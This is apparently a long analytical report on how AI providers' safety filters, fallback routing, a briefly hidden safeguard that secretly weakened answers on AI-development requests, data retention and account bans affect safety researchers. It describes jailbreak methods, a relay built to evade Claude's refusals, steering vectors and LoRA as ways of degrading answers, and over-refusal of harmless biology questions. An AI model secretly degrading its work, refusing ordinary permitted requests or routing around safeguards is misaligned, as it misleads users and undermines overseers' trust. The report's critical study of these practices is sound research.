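Anthropic advised leaving out encoded data where possible, simplifying the instructions or retrying with the older Sonnet 4. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, written for chat users, also suggests explaining how and why the encoded content is used. A researcher running a benchmark can't simplify the questions without changing the test, though the advice is reasonable for someone with a single question.

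### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology blocked. It expected its safeguards as a whole to trigger in less than 5% of sessions. It has since narrowed them several times.

| 2026 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, Fable 5 launches | Most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8 | Exploits and a broad range of offensive tasks go to Opus 4.8 |
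| By 1 July, Fable 5 returns after US export controls | | New classifier added against one jailbreak technique |
| 7 August, biology update | About 85% fewer fallbacks; dual-use requests go to Opus 5 | |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Life-science research still goes to Opus models | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session; finding vulnerabilities allowed |
| 9 November, Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

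Anthropic chose fallback because it considers an answer from Opus a far better experience than a refusal. In some Claude interfaces other than the chat apps and the API, Anthropic says the switch to Opus is automatic and customers can't turn it off, but the system records each switch. A researcher using one of these interfaces can find out later which requests went to Opus, but can't choose to have them blocked instead.

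For the August update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help with far more everyday questions, such as interpreting a lab result, and with more of a clinician's work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

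Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by that much across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says instead that alarms on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine fell by 85%. The two measures might be nearly the same if most blocked requests were elementary, but the second description suggests that researchers saw a smaller improvement.

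Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic measured about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. Blocks fell by 40% for biology and 60% for cybersecurity. If these two fields accounted for nearly all the blocks, the 55% overall drop means that roughly three in four of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

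Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that a drop in blocks isn't a refusal rate. A user can't work out from it how likely her own request is to be blocked. Without the starting rate for virology questions, or even for biology questions in general, a biosecurity lab can't use these percentages to plan a study.

### Tests on harmless biology questions

Few outsiders have measured false-alarm rates. One small, unreviewed test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used academic benchmark, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's filters blocked 43 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

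All 43 blocked questions came from four subjects: high-school biology (15 of 15), virology (11), college chemistry (9) and college medicine (8). One question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filters blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

The 36% overall rate depends on the choice of subjects. The rate was 72% across the four affected subjects, and a test with more mathematics would have produced a lower overall rate. The document emphasizes that the filters blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a difference of four questions could easily be chance. The test also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample. The test covered a single configuration, and the document notes that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time.

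The result fits Anthropic's account of the launch, when it deliberately blocked almost all biology, so it reflects a wide safety margin more than a malfunction. Anecdotes from the first days are consistent with this. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards.

School questions are a poor substitute for the questions a biosecurity researcher asks. Wintermute et al. used more realistic biological research tasks and found that the provider's filters caused most of the refusals. SecureBio's BioTIER is better suited to distinguishing mistaken blocks from those the policy intends, because it separates borderline but harmless prompts from dual-use ones. Blocking a harmless prompt is an error, but blocking a dual-use prompt is correct for an anonymous user and wrong for a verified virologist, so no single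 error rate can describe both kinds of user.

### Complaints about the cybersecurity filters

Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to cover a broad range of offensive tasks, including reconnaissance, writing exploits, and moving between machines inside a network. In launch tests with fallback turned off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the attack tasks, although nobody was trying to evade them. An outside partner rated Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards above those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests, including those using any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

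The complaints, some of them from security specialists, began within hours of the launch, IlSoftware.it reports. Fable 5 then went offline because of US export controls prompted by a jailbreak technique. It returned with an extra classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is the detection rate for one attack and does not measure how much harmless programming the classifier also caught.

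Users soon complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking group reran its tests and traced the apparent decline to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The blogger adds that the model's weights hadn't changed.

Interventions fell by 60% with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic began allowing users to look for software vulnerabilities, which the filters had previously blocked. Some of the drop therefore reflects a more permissive policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, and its filters still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5.

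Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability searches in compiled programs still went to Opus models. Those tasks matter most to a researcher who wants to know how well Fable can attack a system. Defensive work can also trigger a fallback. Le Goff cites an independent evaluation in which asking Fable 5.2 for a plan to harden an application against attack triggered one.

### OpenAI's and Google's filters

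OpenAI has used a similar two-stage design for biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier first identifies conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether their content is dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rerouted risky-looking cybersecurity requests to the older GPT-5.2.

OpenAI reported in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that a monitor would have blocked 98.7% of the conversations its testers had marked as unsafe. A monitor that blocked every biology conversation would score 100% on that measure, so evaluating a monitor also requires its false positive rate.

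Google's Gemini API has filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Customers can adjust how readily each filter blocks content, based on the probability that the content is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. This gives researchers some control that Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer, but the settings don't override Google's prohibited-use policy or its other protections. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to publish a false positive rate for legitimate biosecurity or security research.

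### When two models produce one score

Fallback distorts a benchmark because another model answers part of it. Suppose the classifier flags a share *q* of the tasks. Let *a* be the chosen model's success rate on the unflagged tasks and *b* the fallback model's success rate on the flagged ones:

measured score = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

If *c* is the success rate the chosen model would have had on the flagged tasks, its true score is (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *c*. The error is therefore *q* × (*c* − *b*).

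For example, suppose the classifier flags 40% of the questions on a virology test. Fable answers 70% of the unflagged questions correctly, and Opus answers 45% of the flagged ones correctly. The measured score is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 60%. If Fable could have answered 60% of the flagged questions correctly, its true score would be 66%. An outside researcher can measure everything in the formula except *c*, Fable's accuracy on the flagged questions, because that requires access to the unfiltered model. If she records which model answered each question, she can at least report Fable's 70% on the unflagged questions.

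Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, show the effect. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models have the same weights, and paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If safeguards explain the whole gap, they must have intervened on at least 5.1% of the tasks, since *c* − *b* can't be more than 1. The true share was probably higher, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of the tasks it took over.

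Anthropic scored some blocked tasks as zero without a second attempt. It did this for both Fable versions on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but part of that apparent improvement may come from the difference in scoring.

For Fable 5.2, Anthropic gives a Mythos score wherever safeguards affected the comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work. The gap is smaller than the five points Fable 5.1 lost, but that was on a different benchmark. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists Mythos scores but no Fable scores. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but outside researchers without access to Mythos can't check those scores.

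The loss from each fallback can also grow even as the number of fallbacks falls. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, the same model that Fable 5 used in June. As new versions of Fable improve, *c* goes up while *b* stays the same.

### Launching with broad filters

Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with broad filters so that most people could use it sooner, rather than holding the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It no longer trusted its older, narrower biology filter, partly because models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. The virus is used in gene therapy, but Anthropic feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

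The timing supports Anthropic's argument. Had Anthropic delayed the launch until the August update, programmers and analysts would have gone a little over eight weeks longer without Fable 5. Biologists were hardly worse off, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 in either case. Launching early also gave Anthropic real traffic to learn from, and it required 30-day data retention for Fable 5 partly to help identify false positives.

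Two events also suggest that caution was justified. In a brief test before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. The technique that led to the export controls then appeared within weeks. Both concerned the cybersecurity filters, so they are only indirect evidence about biology.

The benefit of blocking school biology questions is less clear. Opus 4.8 answered every question in the 120-question test, including the virology ones, so a user who fell back to it would have received the same kind of help. A fallback improves security only when Fable could have given a more dangerous answer than Opus, which is unlikely for easy exam questions. But Anthropic couldn't exempt everything that looked like a textbook question, because attackers would have split a dangerous project into textbook questions. It took Anthropic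 until August to work out which exemptions were safe.

Professional biosecurity researchers have so far gained little from the promise to narrow the filters later. Virology was blocked in June and remained blocked after the August update, and Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research. A more accurate classifier can't change this, because it would recognise and block virology more reliably. Anthropic would have to change the rule itself or, as it now proposes, exempt vetted scientists from it.

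## Anthropic's restriction on AI-development requests

For the first few days after Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic ran a safeguard on requests about building frontier AI models. It weakened the model's answers instead of blocking them. Users couldn't see this safeguard, whereas researchers find out when a question triggers the model's biology or cybersecurity filter.

### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

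Anthropic's launch post listed safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that another appeared only in the 319-page system card.

Anthropic has since replaced the original text, but the programmer Simon Willison quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", and Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which prepare enormous amounts of text and feed it to a new model; distributed training infrastructure, which splits the training across many chips; and accelerator design, which is the design of those chips.

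Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could affect a much larger share of those organisations' requests. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the share would be 30%. AI companies probably send more traffic than most customers, which would make this percentage lower.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

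Anthropic named three methods as examples, without specifying which it had put into use or how much worse the answers became.

Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. For instance, a provider could add an instruction to keep the answer general, and the user would see only her own message.

A steering vector changes the model's activations while it writes. To make one, a developer can record the activations for two sets of examples, such as careful and careless code, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a list of numbers, *v*, that points from one kind of code towards the other. If *h* is the model's activation at some layer, the provider replaces it with

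*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength of the push. A very strong push tends to produce nonsense, but a moderate one may only make the code worse.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on, as LoRA did in the subliminal-learning experiments. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, to a weight matrix *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the add-on contains only 65,536. Because the add-on is so small, a provider can switch it on for flagged requests and leave it off for the rest.

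Fable 5 still writes the answer under all three methods, so a log of which model responded doesn't show whether the answer was weakened. Anthropic's original text had ruled out rerouting requests to a lesser model, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described the original safeguard as quietly doing so. Customers also paid full price for weakened answers, as mkotlikov complained in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*.

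These methods can have unintended effects. Anthropic disclosed in the revised system card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it called apparent distress in the model. It reported that the launched version did not increase apparent distress.

### The reversal

Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way. On Interconnects, Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned by definition. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity.

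Anthropic apologised late on 10 June, the day after the launch, for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but didn't think it fully restored trust. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy and wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

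Willison's post also reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it no longer triggers a fallback, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. After the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

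Harmless AI researchers may well face more blocks under the visible system. But nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim about false positives, because users couldn't see the hidden safeguard's mistakes to report them. The visible filters also made obvious mistakes. When Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" that Wednesday, it switched to Opus. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. If the hidden safeguard had weakened an answer by mistake, the user would probably have blamed the model.

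### Safety or competition

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work, and kept both after the reversal. It worries about speeding up other developers whose systems would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also notes that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Because those terms mainly restrain companies that intend to follow them, a classifier adds an obstacle for companies that don't.

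Anthropic makes a related argument in its assessment of the risk from its own models. A misaligned Claude could undermine research at another AI company that relied on it, and Anthropic would be much less able to monitor it there than internally. Anthropic counts the restriction as a partial protection because it gives rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for such work. The hidden version of the restriction fitted this argument badly, because a model that secretly does poor work on a rival's research is close to the danger Anthropic describes, even if its developer arranged it.

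Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. In his view, the frontier keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows. His objection is strong if the aim is to slow AI development overall, because Anthropic's own research speeds it up. Anthropic's stated concern is narrower, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers it restricts. Anthropic does not indicate, in describing the safeguard, that it treats careful rivals better than careless ones.

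Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought that "secret sabotage" greatly helped people who claim that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies. Whatever Anthropic's motive was, that perception can harm safety work in general, because officials who conclude that one safety restriction was meant to protect market share will be more suspicious of the next.

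Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist before leaving the company, suggested that Fable would withhold help with the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Most of that work seems to fall outside the restriction's stated scope. A hospital team training a model to read tumour scans doesn't need to design a chip, although a laboratory pretraining a very large model on protein data might be affected. Neyshabur also objected more broadly that concentrating these capabilities in a few companies slows science, an objection that would apply even if the classifier made no mistakes.

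In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to refuse to let others build frontier models with Fable, even if part of the reason is commercial. But he calls hiding the safeguard "a serious mistake", which Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. His view seems about right, because a company doesn't have to help its competitors, but it should tell customers when they aren't getting the product they paid for.

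It is harder to tell how much the restriction slows anyone down. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, averaged a speedup of about 70 times, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8. A rival who falls back to Opus 4.8 therefore loses a substantial part of the speedup on this kind of task. But the older Opus 4.7 averaged 51 times, so a rival could recover some of the loss by using that model instead. Anthropic also reported that AI assistance had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress, and that the benefit was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. The restricted tasks are largely engineering, so the restriction is aimed at the work where Fable helps most.

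### What secrecy does to an experiment

Blocks and visible fallbacks also damage a researcher's data, but the researcher knows which answers they affected. When degradation is hidden, a bad answer looks like a fair sample of Fable 5's work.

Suppose she gives Fable 5 and a competing model the same 1,000 tasks on training infrastructure, and each could solve 70% of them. A hidden safeguard affects 40% of the tasks and halves Fable's success rate on those to 35%. Fable's measured score is then

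0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.56

The competitor scores 70% and Fable 56%. With 1,000 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the 14-point gap looks overwhelming. A larger test would make her more confident in the wrong conclusion, because it would reduce random error but not the safeguard's effect.

If the safeguard were visible, she could drop the 400 flagged tasks for both models. Assuming the flagged and unflagged tasks are equally hard for each model, both would score about 70% on the remaining 600. Her result would cover fewer tasks, but it would be correct for those.

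She can't repair the hidden case with arithmetic either. If the safeguard affects a share *q* of the tasks and lowers the success rate on them by *d*, then

measured score = true score − *q* × *d*

The 14-point gap could come from a safeguard that lowers scores by 35 points on 40% of the tasks, a safeguard that lowers them by 70 points on 20% of the tasks, or a model that is simply 14 points worse. She sees only the final score, which is the same in all three cases.

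Anthropic accidentally created a similar problem in its training-speed test. It hadn't controlled which type of processor each run used, so the results partly reflected the hardware. Opus 4.7 was about 16% ahead of Opus 4.6 in the published figures, but about 65% ahead when Anthropic repeated the test on a single processor type. Anthropic could find and correct the error because it controlled the machines, whereas an outside researcher can't turn off a hidden safeguard and rerun her test.

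A hidden safeguard would interfere most with sabotage studies such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated laboratory. If Fable 5 wrote faulty training code in such a test, the evaluators would want to know whether it did so deliberately or by mistake. The safeguard adds a third possible explanation, because it would also make a capable model do unusually poor work on AI research, which is the pattern the evaluators are looking for.

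A researcher could look for hidden degradation by describing one problem in two ways, such as asking how to schedule a calculation across 10,000 chips, first for training a language model and then for a weather simulation. Consistently worse answers to the first version would be suspicious, but the model might just be better at weather simulations. A comparison with answers from before the safeguard would be more convincing, but Fable 5 launched with the safeguard, so the public had no unaffected version to test.

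The hidden version of the restriction was in place so briefly that it probably spoiled few published results. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI-development tasks in its first days should still repeat those tests.

### Where alignment research falls

Anthropic says the restriction targets a narrow set of tasks and should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. It would probably not affect most of the safety experiments described so far, because they fine-tune existing models on a few thousand examples and need far less infrastructure than a frontier company has.

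Some safety research requires large-scale training. One way to make an open-weight model safer is to remove dangerous material from its training text, and testing this properly means training models from scratch. In 2025, a team that included researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Researchers who study how misbehaviour develops during reinforcement learning may also want to train the largest open models, which means spreading the work over several servers. Some interpretability work, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, involves training large additional networks on the model's activations.

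The code for a safety research project can look the same as a competitor's. Anthropic's examples describe tasks rather than purposes, and a pretraining pipeline for a safety study does much the same job as one for a commercial chatbot. A short piece of code doesn't always show a project's scale either, since the same program may run on 64 chips or several thousand depending on its settings. Mkotlikov's objection that Anthropic alone decides what counts as frontier work therefore applies to safety researchers as much as to rival companies.

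Anthropic doesn't publish how often this classifier flags safety research. In its test on safety-coding requests, Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5, which is a little reassuring. But the test measured only refusals, so a quietly weakened answer would have counted as help.

Anthropic has published no exemption for AI research either. Its system card for Fable 5.1 names verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, and TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* lists the same two as the ways to apply for Mythos 5.2. Unlike a virologist, a researcher who wants help with a pretraining experiment would therefore have to approach Anthropic without a programme designed for her work.

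An exemption would be harder to design here than in biology. A vetted virologist can use the model's help without publishing anything dangerous. But a safety laboratory that finds a more efficient way to train models will usually want to publish it, and every developer can then use it. Anthropic could limit an exemption to projects below a stated size, or review what the laboratory plans to release. Without an exemption, researchers can still get help from an Opus model or from another company's model.

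### The restriction since June

Anthropic kept the restriction after the first version of Fable. Its help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 still lists a narrow set of frontier development tasks that the safeguards block. The examples now include kernel development, as well as distributed training and chip design. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation efficiently on a chip, and some interpretability researchers write their own. Anthropic may have widened the restriction, or it may only be describing it more fully.

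The restriction's status in Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is less clear. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that Anthropic strengthened its protection against distillation. Neither mentions AI development, so researchers in this field can't tell whether the 55% drop in blocks applies to their requests. There is no public sign that Anthropic has removed the restriction.

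There is no public sign that OpenAI or Google filters requests for help with building AI models, although both forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. This is decent evidence that neither has a visible filter, because users would have complained about one. It is much weaker evidence that neither has a hidden filter, because outsiders would have struggled to discover Anthropic's from the answers alone. They learned of it because Anthropic described it in the system card.

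## Abuse detection and suspended accounts

Filters and refusals act on one request at a time. Developers also search stored conversations for abuse, and a researcher can lose her account over messages that the model answered normally.

### How developers find abuse afterwards

Some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. Spying and extortion campaigns can also look like ordinary programming until someone reads the requests together.

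Automated systems do most of this reading. In 2025 Anthropic described hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries, so reviewers can notice patterns that no single conversation reveals. For its most capable models, Anthropic says its staff can't read stored business conversations by default. If the automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log records each time they do.

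Investigators also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers abuse it had found since December 2025, mentions shared proxy servers and randomly generated email addresses. When Anthropic shuts down a weapons project, it bans every account it can connect to the people involved. It connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for attack drones, and eight of those accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. The same method could link the accounts of everyone in a university laboratory.

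Penalties often start with a warning. Anthropic warns API users when violations across the whole API account reach certain thresholds, so flags from several people in one laboratory add up. OpenAI warns users about certain violations and may deactivate the account if they don't fix the problem in time.

### Why red-teamers stand out

Repeated attempts are a red-teamer's normal method, and she may need more of them than a criminal does. Suppose a jailbreak works 1% of the time. An attacker needs 100 attempts on average and can stop at the first success. A researcher who wants to measure the success rate has to keep going. If *p* is the true rate and she makes *n* independent attempts, the standard error of her estimate is

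√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If *p* is 1%, she needs about 1,100 attempts to reduce the standard error to 0.3 percentage points. That is eleven times the attacker's traffic, and she has to repeat the attempts for every jailbreak and every model she compares.

A safety researcher probably sends all her harmful test requests from one account in her own name, while a careful attacker spreads them over many. A limit on the number of harmful requests per account will therefore tend to catch the researcher first. Judging accounts by the share of harmful requests instead wouldn't help much, since a red-team account may send little else. A human reviewer could recognise prompts from a published test, but attackers can copy published tests too.

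### Thirty days of stored data

Some business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic ended this for Claude Fable 5 and its other Mythos-class models when Fable launched. It now keeps data from these models for 30 days and then deletes it, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

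Data retention is awkward for research on confidential material. A team studying how Fable 5 responds to people in crisis might want to use real transcripts, after promising the participants that nobody outside the team would read them. A security laboratory might have details of a software flaw that the maker hasn't fixed yet. The exception for flagged data makes this worse for safety researchers, because their prompts are the most likely to be flagged, kept for longer and read by a reviewer. Researchers can still use Claude models outside the Mythos class without retention.

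Businesses, including Microsoft, also objected, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) still makes 30-day data retention the default for every Mythos-class model, including Fable 5.2, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention for Fable, but only for "their own internal business applications", which may not cover a university study.

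The permanent alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems scan it there, and any flags go to the customer's staff. This could suit a red-teaming laboratory well, because the person reading the flag would know about the experiment. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, in industries such as banking, healthcare and law, and its announcement doesn't mention universities. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system with a similar aim, which sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the conversation.

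### Researchers who lost accounts

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had each suspended accounts over public-interest research, and that Midjourney had done so most often. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers, so others can't check those cases.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without giving a warning or a reason. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney's blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The company also changed its terms to threaten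 to pursue users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money.

No case from 2025 seems to be as well documented. The clearest from 2026 is a forum post, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, by someone who describes themselves as a PhD candidate in language model security. OpenAI deactivated their account for "Cyber Abuse" while they were studying sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), among other things. They lost their prepaid credits and more than two years of conversations. They report that an OpenAI specialist then reviewed the work and wrote that the company had "incorrectly issued a warning", but that the account stayed locked. An OpenAI employee replied that support would investigate and closed the thread, so the outcome isn't public. Nobody has independently confirmed the story.

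In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security worker describes a similar experience with Anthropic. He used Claude for code review, threat modelling and occasional bug-hunting. Anthropic closed his chat and API access and blocked him from opening another account with his phone number. He believes an automated system mistook his work for a violation.

The evidence for a case that matters more to evaluators is only second-hand. *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses* reports that Anthropic investigated a ban after complaints on social media about evaluation harnesses, the programs that run a set of tests on a model. A company representative blamed an automated account classifier and said Anthropic doesn't ban people for using harnesses with other models. If the report is right, the classifier flagged the account even though the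 policy allowed the work.

Timing alone doesn't show that research caused a ban. In June 2026, OpenAI mistakenly suspended many accounts because of a bug and later restored them. A computer science student who lost access the same day wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that others had their accounts back while he was still waiting. If he had been testing jailbreaks that week, he would naturally have assumed that they caused his suspension.

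### The five biology cases

The bans in Anthropic's September report are much harder to judge. The report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology that could also help a weapons programme. Two involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property.

| The work | What worried Anthropic | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
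| Grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | Planned at a military institute; access through a relay that hid users' locations | Blocked the requests |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Could produce a strain with pandemic potential; the researcher hid their location and identity | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
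| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Same knowledge could weaken or strengthen a virus; access through a reseller | Allowed it; Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | State-supported; covered paralysing toxins as well as painkillers | Allowed most of it |
| Redesign of toxins by computer for a national programme | Researcher asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports | Allowed most of it |

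Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told New York Times reporter Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya work was "meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He still found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning.

Good intentions wouldn't settle the question, because a scientist can be honest about her project and still be contributing to a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive.

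Concealing one's location is weak evidence of a harmful purpose in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The chikungunya researchers worked in such countries, where nearly all users have to hide their location, whether they are working on a weapon or a vaccine. Anthropic's own search supports this. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

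Military involvement is also ambiguous, since the US Army has its own institute for defensive research on dangerous pathogens. The vague progress reports are harder to explain innocently, because scientists usually tell their funders which toxin they are working on, even if they hide unpublished results from rivals.

The relay in the chikungunya case is the strongest evidence that someone was deliberately getting round the safeguards. Its developer built it to take prompts that Claude would refuse and send them to another company's more permissive model. But the developer ran a platform for dozens of life scientists, and some of the platform's customers may have been tired of false alarms. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

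For the bans in the two toxin cases, Anthropic cites its rule against use from unsupported regions, which applies whatever the user requests. The report therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would ban a virologist at an American university for the same work. Anthropic's filter allowed the orthopoxvirus application because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The filter would presumably have blocked the chikungunya application from her too, but Anthropic says elsewhere that being blocked isn't in itself a violation.

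The scientists are not known to have replied publicly. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. This is fair to people Anthropic doesn't accuse of anything, but it means they can't easily answer the report and outsiders can't check it. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, read the report before publication and found it alarming. Weber called the scientists "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes well beyond what Anthropic claims to know.

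John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that he is uncomfortable with companies making such value judgements for society without democratic oversight. Governments regulate work with dangerous pathogens, but they don't generally decide who may ask a model about it.

The operator of the chikungunya relay was back within days of the bans, and Claude later helped edit research papers from the same project. The papers now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. A researcher who uses her real name and her university's payment card can't return so easily. Anthropic concludes that filters aren't enough for this kind of biology and that it also needs stored data and proof of who its users are.

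### Appeals and reversals

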